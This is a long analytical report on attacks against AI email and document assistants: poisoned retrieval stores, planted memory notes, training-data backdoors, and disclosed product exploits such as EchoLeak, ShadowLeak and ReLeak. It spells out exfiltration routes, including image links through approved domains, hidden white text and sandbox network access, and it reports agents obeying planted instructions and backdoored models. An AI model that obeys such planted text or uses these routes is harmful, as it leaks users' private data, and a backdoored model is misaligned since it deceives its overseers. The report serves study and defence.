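The experiments measure what an agent did, but mostly not whether it had good reason to do it. If Ines's assistant pays a thief because a forged message looked exactly like the supplier's, it has lost her money but may not have reasoned badly, since a careful bookkeeper with the same evidence might have paid too.

The failures in *AgentPhishing* are fairly clear, because a careful employee would not email an access code to an outsider, however friendly the request. In the simulated market, a buyer's agent that accepted a restaurant's invented award as real may have made a reasonable choice, since it had no independent record of awards to check. Forcepoint's summariser is harder to judge. The email did contain the €46,200 figure it reported, but a good summary would have mentioned that the same email also gave the invoice as €8,650, so that Ines could ask the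 supplier which was right.

Researchers could distinguish carelessness from reasonable error by giving the agent a way to check whether a message is true. They could send it one genuine change of bank details and one false one, and put a record that distinguishes them somewhere it can search. An agent that pays both without checking the record has been careless. If the agent checks but the attacker has forged the record too, paying is a mistake almost anyone would have made.

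## Experiments with poisoned document stores, memories and training data

An agent that checks a suspicious message against the firm's records depends on those records being genuine. For example, Ines's assistant might look up the tile supplier's bank account in a shared folder where an attacker has already put a false supplier list.

How soon planted material can do harm depends on where the attacker puts it. A poisoned document in a store can do harm as soon as someone asks a question that matches it. A note planted in the agent's memory has no effect until a later session, and poisoned training data has none until a developer trains and releases a new model, which can take many months.

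### How a search finds a planted document

A firm's files are far too long to fit into a context, so the software has to choose a few passages for each question. The usual method has four steps:

1. The software divides the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage $d$ into a list of numbers, $E(d)$, so that passages about similar things get similar lists.
2. When Ines asks a question $q$, the embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too, $E(q)$.
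3. The software scores each passage by how closely its list points in the same direction as the question's:

$$s(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}.$$

4. The software copies the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the context, and the language model writes its answer from them.

The score reflects what a passage is about. It does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether it is true. But if the software copies five passages, a false document that ranks sixth never reaches the model, so a planted text must first be found and then believed:

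$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{found}).$$

If the text contains an instruction, the model has to obey it rather than believe it.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived these two conditions and tested an attack that met both. They picked questions and chose a false answer to each, such as "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. Their attacker could add texts to the store but could not read the rest of it or query the language model. On one set of general questions, planting five texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones produced the false answer 97% of the time.

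This result is less surprising than the size of the store suggests, because texts on other subjects are unlikely to be retrieved. The five planted texts could also fill all five places in the context, leaving no genuine passage to contradict them. The attacker had to know the question in advance, but some questions are easy to guess, such as a request for a supplier's bank details, which any firm will eventually need to look up.

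Who can plant a document depends on the store. Anyone who has Ines's address can email her one. Anyone with editing rights to a shared drive, including clients and disgruntled staff, can add one there. If the store draws on the web, an attacker can edit a Wikipedia page or publish a site.

### The search as a barrier

Most benchmarks put the attacker's text where the agent is certain to read it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search would find it. They used 11 public collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, chose 100 questions for each, and planted one text per question. An ordinary injected instruction never reached the top five results. Text optimised for the search nearly always reached them on most collections, and usually did so more than 80% of the time on the two hardest.

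The search never picked the ordinary instruction, but this is only limited reassurance. The instruction told the model to answer "Yes" and had nothing to do with the questions, so no search by subject would have picked it. By contrast, an email about a tile delivery would match a question about tile deliveries without special preparation.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack failed more often when the genuine documents already matched the question closely. A planted text is therefore less likely to succeed on a subject that the firm's files cover extensively than on one they barely mention.

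Chang and colleagues also repeated the attack from *PoisonedRAG* with one planted text per question instead of five. It succeeded 58% of the time with Llama 2 7B. The drop from 97% may be partly due to the model, which is small and older. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also allowed only one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

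For the email experiment, the team used the mailbox of a real employee from the Enron collection, the published emails of a collapsed energy company. A language model wrote ten questions that this person might plausibly ask, and the team planted one malicious email for each. The search found the email in almost every run. These are the results for two of the attacker's goals, with ranges covering two versions of the optimised text:

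| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Steal login keys, one agent | 2–4% | 22–26% |
| Steal login keys, team of agents | 72–80% | 36–42% |
| Email a phishing link to all contacts, one agent | 92–98% | 58–84% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% therefore applies only to GPT-4o working as a team of agents, where one agent assigns tasks to the others. Stealing the keys required running a program supplied by the attacker, which a single GPT-4o agent hardly ever did. In the team, the agent that runs programs received the code from another agent and never saw the email or the user's request, so it had little to indicate that the code was malicious. In ordinary email work, however, the single agent sent the phishing link almost every time.

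GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones follow such instructions much less often in simulated inboxes. The finding about searches should stay relevant for longer, because the embedding model chooses the passages before the language model processes them. However, the attacker needed to know or guess which embedding model the victim used, and in one pairing a wrong guess cut retrieval to 10%. Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings, but many real systems also match keywords or use another model to reorder the results. Either step might push a planted text out of the top five.

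Planted documents are harder to identify than to remove. Removing one only requires deleting the file and its entry in the search index. To counter planted documents, Chang and colleagues tried rewording the user's question, filtering out unnatural text and masking random words, but none of these worked for long against an attacker who adapted. A record of which passages the software retrieved for each answer would help more, because an investigator could use it to trace a wrong payment to the file behind it.

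### How one email affects later sessions

An agent's persistent memory stores facts and preferences from earlier sessions so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every invoice from then on.

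In their notation, the memory after session $t$ and the notes that reach the next session are

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1}).$$

The memory software updates the agent's stored notes using everything in a session, including any emails the agent read. When the user makes a new request, the software selects the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context. The attacker writes one of those emails and needs no access after that.

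An attacker's text can also gain authority when an agent saves it as a note. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that saved notes enter the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than tool results. A defence that checks only incoming emails will miss the note.

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more access. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document store and that the user's request would contain a particular phrase, which a stranger normally can't arrange. The agents, built for driving, question answering and medical records, retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. (The paper's abstract puts attack success above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better.)

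In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that needs no direct access to an agent's memory. The attacker was an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users, and planted false records just by asking it questions. A medical agent could then answer a question about one patient with another patient's prescription. On agents built with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to store a false record succeeded, and the attack as a whole worked 76.8% of the time. The attack would not reach a private assistant like Ines's, but it might work on one that her whole office shares.

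### A hundred harmless sessions

Das and colleagues used only an email to attack a simulated assistant that could read, search and send mail. In the first session, the assistant read the attacker's message, and the memory software stored some of it. The assistant then completed up to 100 harmless sessions before the user asked for advice on money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents, including personal details in the question. The attack counted as successful only if the assistant emailed all of those details to the attacker.

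The team used an automated search to improve the emails against a practice version of the assistant, then tested them on new conversations. These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence in place:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable list of notes | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts extracted by another model | 80% | 85% | 0% |
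| Searchable archive of conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent conversations kept in the context | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the memory caused nearly all of the successes. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack worked about as well after 100 sessions as it did immediately.

The percentages are less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions and ran 20 trials, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for the searchable archive and 33 for conversations kept in the context. The attacker also knew the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory. An attacker can learn much of this by signing up for the same product, but would do worse against a private system whose details they had to guess.

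Yang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with five memory systems that developers can download. They chained AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack tasks into series of sessions and planted one text in a single tool result. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session:

| Memory system | Ordinary text | Optimised text | Mixed tasks after a long history |
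|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |

In the tests shown in the last column, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations when the poisoned text arrived. Those conversations competed with it for space in the context, and Letta never acted on the poisoned text. An assistant that has worked for Ines for two years may therefore be harder to poison than a new one.

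The systems differed mostly in what happened after they saved the text. Graphiti stored some version of the ordinary text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one banking run, it stored the text word for word, but its search returned a set of extracted facts that didn't include the text.

An agent can also ignore an instruction when first reading it but follow it later. With Mem0, the optimised text succeeded immediately in 10% of runs and at least once in later sessions in 40%. The two rates are not directly comparable because the later sessions gave the attack more chances to succeed, but a test that stopped after one session would have missed most of these failures.

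### Getting a planted note out

If the memory is a readable list, as in ChatGPT's saved memories, Ines can look through it and delete a note she doesn't recognise. According to Das and colleagues, a searchable archive leaves no trace that a user can inspect.

Deleting the original note may not remove the attacker's instruction, because when an agent acts on a planted note, the memory software can save a record of the action that also contains the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the optimised text included at least one such copy, and 13% included only copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several notes containing the same instruction may also make it look like an established rule. Removing every copy requires either searching all the notes written since the email arrived or restoring the memory from an earlier date and losing the genuine notes written since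 then.

Preventing the software from saving the note is easier but costs something. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated defences against memory poisoning as few. Das and colleagues tried four of them on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- Saving only the user's own messages cut the success rate to between 5% and 10%. The assistant then forgot its own advice: with the searchable archive, its success at recalling earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.
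- Saving nothing from a session in which the agent had read mail cut the rate to 5% or less. But the assistant can't remember a new phone number that a client sends by email.
- Shortening each note to 80 characters left rates of 20% to 85%, because a short enough instruction still fits.
- Blocking outgoing mail in any session that had read the inbox, or had loaded a note from such a session, cut the rate to zero. The assistant could then no longer read a message and answer it without the user stepping in.

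A proof supports the zero result from the tests. A planted note can have an effect only if the software loads it, and loading it switches off the tools for sending mail. The proof assumes that the software labels every note correctly. It covers only theft, so a planted note could still cause a false account number to appear on Ines's screen.

Memory poisoning has also left the laboratory, since companies have tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, as Microsoft reported in February 2026.

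### Reading an email does not retrain the model

When Ines's assistant reads an email, the text enters the context but does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. If the software saves nothing, the email has no influence on the next session. A text can change the parameters only if a developer adds it to a dataset and trains the model on it.

Developers first pretrain a model on a large amount of text, much of it from the public web, and then post-train it on smaller datasets so that it follows instructions and uses tools. Anyone who publishes web pages may get them into pretraining data. Post-training data is harder to reach, although developers often buy it from outside contractors.

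Researchers mostly study backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its context. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each setting three times.

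The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. If a fixed number is enough, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide the same few documents.

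The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The result is strong evidence about how many documents it takes to implant a backdoor, but it does not show that an attacker could take over an email assistant with 250 web pages.

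### From gibberish to tool calls

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that type computer commands.

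The backdoor survived the clean post-training. In models with 4 billion parameters, it worked on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. It worked on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters in other material that the agent read, which is closer to an attack by email. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

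Both rates count a request as a success if the agent produced the command in any of 32 tries. The average chance of success on a single try could be as low as 8% for the file path and 0.35% for the rare string, figures calculated by assuming that all requests were equally hard.

A share of 0.1% is also far more poison than the gibberish experiment used: about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in its 250 documents. Hu and colleagues did one run with the rare string that was close to the smaller amount, with about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents. The agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests within 32 tries. So an amount of text that reliably produces gibberish had only a slight effect on an agent's actions, at least in a small model.

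The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file path. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. The trend is a reason to test larger models, but it can't predict the results because it covers only three sizes, all far below those of commercial models.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen the poison's effect instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users,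 and trained again from the start. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

A simplified version of their explanation treats German as the sum of one effect from the task, $w_{\text{task}}$, and another from the name, $w_{\text{name}}$. In the poisoned lists the two always occur together, so training establishes only that

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{name}} = 1,$$

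and the model tends to credit the task. An everyday question to the model has nothing to do with number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the German, which forces $w_{\text{task}} = 0$ and leaves $w_{\text{name}} = 1$.

The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. After training on examples of cheating on simple tasks, under a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time. When clean examples made up 80% of the training data, that rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary system prompt did not change.

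This is compatible with the finding that later clean training weakens a backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean examples in from the start and made them closely resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, and too few poisoned examples produced no effect. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters and used no tools. Inspectors who train a test model on a suspicious dataset alone may find nothing wrong and approve examples that create a backdoor in the full mixture.

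### From an agent's records into its training

Developers collect records of agents' work to teach later models how to use tools, so an email that an agent reads can end up in training data. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoors planted through such records, including some from an attacker who had no access to the training process and only altered the agent's working environment. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which altering a tiny share of the records implanted a backdoor and also improved the agent's performance, which gave the developers good reason to think the training had gone well.

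Developers cannot delete a poisoned document from a trained model, so they can either remove it from the dataset and train again, which is very expensive for a large model, or continue training on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further training could erase a backdoor in a tool-using agent, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it into different behaviour. A developer who tests only for the original behaviour could wrongly conclude that a rerouted backdoor is gone.

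### Access, persistence and evidence

| | Document store | Agent's memory | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to add a document, or an email address | An email that the agent reads and the software saves | A way into a developer's dataset |
| What brings it into use | A question on a matching subject | A later session that loads the note | A trigger in the model's context |
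| How long it lasts | Until somebody deletes the document | Until somebody deletes the note and its copies | Until retraining, or sometimes further training |
| Who can remove it | The firm | The user or the provider | The model's developer |

For email assistants, the evidence on memory poisoning is the strongest. Two research teams showed that a single planted text could affect later sessions, using recent models and several types of memory, although both tested simulated assistants. There is strong evidence that assistants retrieve planted text from document stores, but weaker evidence that they obey it, because the email experiment used models from 2024.

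The most carefully controlled experiment put 250 poisoned documents in training data, but it only tested whether models could be made to produce gibberish. The evidence that poisoned training data can cause harmful tool calls comes mainly from small models, in experiments that used far more poisoned data or had a very low success rate. An attacker who wants Ines's contracts would also have to wait for a new model and hope that her assistant will run on it. Poisoning training data makes more sense for someone who wants to reach every customer of an AI company at once.

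## Vulnerabilities demonstrated in products people use

Security researchers attack commercial products, normally in accounts they control, to test whether an attack can get past the products' filters, permissions and display software. Experiments in simulated offices don't settle this. When an attack works, the researchers usually tell the vendor privately and publish after the fix. A serious flaw may also get an entry in CVE, a public register of software vulnerabilities, with a number, a short description and a severity score.

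The resulting case reports describe one attack closely, but they have no control group and seldom give a count of failed attempts.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, worked out how to steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. The attack exploited Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic analysis of the case, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

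The attacker controlled only the text of the email and needed no account at the company. The employee did not have to open the email, but Copilot read it only if the employee later asked a question about work and Copilot's search for an answer turned up the email. According to the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), that search covered the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats.

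The attack had four stages:

1. The email had to pass a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. Its instructions could pass for a request to the employee, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot's search had to find the email, although the attacker could not know what the employee would ask. Aim Labs wrote it to match questions on a range of workplace subjects.
3. Copilot had to put the most sensitive information in its context into a web address and include that address in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed some of the ways to write one.
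4. The data had to leave. In Aim's first version, the employee had to click the link. In a later version the address belonged to an image, which a browser fetches by itself as soon as it displays the answer. Microsoft allowed images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

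The email also kept Copilot from citing it. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer with what looked like a broken image.

Copilot could not send email in this setting, so neither of the obvious precautions in Ines's case, removing the tool for sending mail or making the software ask her before using it, would have helped. The data leaked because a browser displayed Copilot's answer, and few designers would think to require confirmation for that.

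The attack could take only what was in Copilot's context, which included the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. What it could steal therefore depended largely on what the employee asked. A question about a planned merger, for example, might have exposed far more than one about the canteen menu.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that an email from outside an organisation should not be able to relate to data from inside it. This rule is too strict for an email assistant, which has to consult internal records to answer an outside client's question about an unpaid invoice. A workable rule would have to depend on where the internal data is sent, which in EchoLeak was a stranger's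 server.

### The vendor's response and the official record

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim disclosed the details only after the fix, on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft's changes reportedly let customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though they lose some relevant answers as a result.

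Microsoft scored the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it at 7.5 (high), according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both gave it 3.9 for how easy the attack is, but Microsoft gave it 4.7 for damage and NIST gave it 3.6. Microsoft judged that the harm extended beyond Copilot itself and that an attacker could tamper with some data, while NIST judged that neither was the case. The scores don't measure how often the attack works.

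CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected, and Aim Labs knew of none either. The record containing CISA's entry also includes an automated forecast from November 2026, which estimates the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days at about 7%, higher than for 94% of all vulnerabilities. This forecast is less useful because Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier.

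Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are defensible because Aim's claim to novelty is fairly narrow. Ravia says that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at the malicious material or the attacker could extract only very restricted data. In EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the malicious email through its own search.

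### ReLeak: three more ways out of Copilot

On 3 December 2026, the same team published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, so the team now works as Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and each used a different exit, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes:

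- Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved an Office or PDF file containing a link with the information in it. Microsoft's background software later processed the file, and the information left the company.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the information straight to an outside server. Copilot runs such programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no network connection.

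The first of these closely resembles EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft may have blocked the route in Aim's report without checking whether other services on the list could be used the same way, although Bing could also have acquired the relevant behaviour later. The other two routes depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Faisal concludes that each new ability created another way to extract data.

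Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The sandbox fix therefore took four to seven weeks, and the other two took about three months. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6. Cato knows of no affected customers.

The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. This is a fair criticism of Microsoft's defences against prompt injection, which stopped none of the three attacks. It is less convincing as a judgment on how hard Copilot is to attack, because it is unclear how many attempts it took to produce the three successes published in 2026 or the one in 2025.

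### A summary that exposed dozens of emails

The case closest to Ines's involved Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Willison (2026) describes it in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted message in the inbox made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an online form owned by the attacker.

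Superhuman's software, like Microsoft's, loaded images only from approved sites. These included a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, so a request for an "image" there could submit data to a form. Willison identifies the rule allowing images from this address as the root cause, and credits Superhuman with treating the report as urgent and issuing a fix.

The root cause could equally be the image rule or the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Superhuman could fix the rule at once with ordinary software, but nobody knows how to fix the model completely. The repair blocked one way for data to leave but left the assistant susceptible to planted instructions, so a malicious email might still have been able to falsify the summary.

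An attacker can also steal more when the user asks for a summary of recent mail than when the user asks a narrow question, because the assistant has to read many messages to write the summary. In this case, the assistant did most of the searching the attacker needed while carrying out the user's request.

### A shared document and a research agent

Attackers can also reach an assistant through a file. In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on Connectors, a ChatGPT feature that links the assistant to services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives the example of a company whose HR department keeps its manuals on SharePoint. Employees can connect the site to ChatGPT and ask questions instead of searching the manuals.

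An attacker hid instructions in a Google Doc as white text at font size 1. ChatGPT read them and accessed data in the victim's Google Drive. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker only had to share the document with the victim, who did not need to do anything with it. Sharing a Google Doc requires only the recipient's email address, so a document can be as easy to deliver as an email, though it has no effect until ChatGPT reads it.

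Radware, another security company, attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. Deep Research reads many sources, which can include the user's Gmail, and writes a report on them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email, with instructions in tiny or white text, made the agent send data from the inbox to an attacker without the user seeing any sign of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*, the attack worked only if the user had connected Gmail and asked for sources from the web.

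Radware stresses that in ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers. No request left the victim's computer, so the company's security software had nothing to inspect, and only OpenAI could have seen the theft as it happened. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, which the company could have logged or blocked, although a request to Teams would hardly have stood out. Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

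### What recurs

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The email and document cases all fit this description, and they show that each of the three features is ordinary.

Malicious text reached the assistants because they selected what to read. Unlike an employee who opens a suspicious attachment, the Copilot user never decided to consult the attacker's email, and would have had no reason to expect a question about company policy to retrieve it.

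The assistants could reach private data because they had the same access as the user, whatever the task. Copilot did not need chat histories to answer a question about parental leave, but it could search them. Customers pay for this broad access, so vendors are unlikely to remove it.

Microsoft and Superhuman had both anticipated that images could be used to send data out, and had drawn up lists of approved sites. The EchoLeak, Superhuman and Bing attacks got around these lists by sending data to an approved site, where a service passed it on or stored it. Such a list checks only the name in a web address, but safety depends on what every service at that address does with the request, including services that other teams or companies maintain and may change later.

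Attackers can also succeed without planting text in a mailbox. In 2026 Varonis, a security company, published details of three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, each of which needed one click on a legitimate-looking link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes the latest, which Microsoft patched on 18 August. In the same month, Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reported that one crafted link could make the assistant made by Atlassian, a software company, send out company data. Atlassian has fixed that flaw too. A firm that kept every stranger's email away from its assistant would still have been exposed to these attacks, because the assistant would still have had broad access to data and ways to send it out.

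### What a case report proves

A case report of one successful attack is enough to prove that a particular product, as its vendor ran it at the time, could be exploited. EchoLeak got past Copilot's classifier, link filter, list of approved sites and practice of citing its sources, which shows that prompt injection can work against deployed products with safeguards as well as bare models in laboratories.

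Frequency is another matter. An attack like EchoLeak works with probability

$$P = p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4,$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that the email passes the filter and each later term is the chance that the next stage succeeds once the previous ones have. A demonstration proves only that none of the four was zero. Suppose the filter, the model and the exit each fail 90% of the time. If half of the employee's questions retrieve the email, the chance of theft per question is 36%. If one question in a hundred retrieves it, the chance is 0.7%. The published report could read exactly the same in both cases. Ravia says that Aim's email was retrieved for questions on various topics, but gives no rate. By contrast, OpenAI did give a success rate for the email about a company restructuring.

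Even a low retrieval rate may not protect users for long, because an unread email stays in the mailbox and Copilot could retrieve it each time the user asks a new question about work.

It is hard to tell from an old case how vulnerable a product is now, because all of these products run on their vendors' servers, where the vendor can change the model, filters or features at any time. Copilot ran on GPT-4 when Aim Labs attacked it. After a fix, outsiders cannot repeat the attack to check the details, as they could with an ordinary program by installing an old version. Reddy and Gujral's analysis of EchoLeak cites Aim Labs for nearly every step, so it does not independently confirm the attack.

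The reports are better evidence of past exposure. These are the intervals between the private report and the fix:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | about 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | early August 2025 | about 7 weeks |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | about 8 months |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 4 to 16 weeks |

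Anyone else who found the same flaw could have exploited it during that time or earlier. Customers did not know they needed to be careful.

Whether anyone was harmed is the hardest thing to establish. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used EchoLeak, and this finding is somewhat credible because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. But victims could hardly have come forward, because the attack was designed so that they would not notice it. For ShadowLeak, only OpenAI had useful records. In both cases, the company best placed to look for victims also had the most to lose by finding them. The lack of known victims is therefore stronger evidence that no large-scale theft happened than that no data was stolen at all.

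### Who publishes, and why

Researchers mostly publish attacks that work, so published cases make products look easier to attack than they are. Ravia's report is unusual in describing some dead ends. Aim Labs tried to get data out through SharePoint, but the best route it found required the employee to accept a stranger's invitation. Published cases also miss flaws that vendors fix quietly or criminals do not report, which makes products look safer than they are. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws exist or which assistant is safest. Copilot and ChatGPT appear so often partly because flaws in famous products attract more attention.

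Most discoverers of these flaws sell protection against them. Ravia writes that no existing public safeguard prevents scope violations, then recommends safeguards that Aim Labs has developed. Cato sells security for AI agents. The flaws can still be real despite this commercial interest. Microsoft had reason to play EchoLeak down, but gave it a higher severity score than NIST did. Claims that both the discoverer and the vendor acknowledge, such as the existence of a flaw and the date of its fix, are reliable. Claims that only the discoverer makes deserve more caution, especially about how new an attack is or how easily criminals could use it.

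Later accounts can introduce further distortions. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It did work against a real product, but according to their own timeline, nobody is known to have used it outside research. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database with an AI-generated summary, says that Zenity's demonstration exploited ChatGPT "to cause harm". Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) presents the ReLeak research as a "campaign" by hackers that "looks to steal data from victims". In Faisal's article on the same research, a subheading attributes the statement that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but the text below attributes it to Cato, which cannot see Microsoft's records.

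## What attackers have been seen to send

Researchers found the flaws in Copilot, ChatGPT and Superhuman by looking for them, but what attackers send to AI agents is harder to learn. Anyone can search a public copy of the web for planted instructions and publish a count. Email is private, so only mail providers and security companies can search it on a large scale. The best measurements therefore come from web pages.

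### Planted instructions on the web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, for text addressed to AI systems. Much of what it found came from individual site owners. Some jokingly told visiting AIs to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to add useful context or favour their business, and some tried to keep AIs away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained instructions to delete the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

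Google repeated the search on later copies of the web and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

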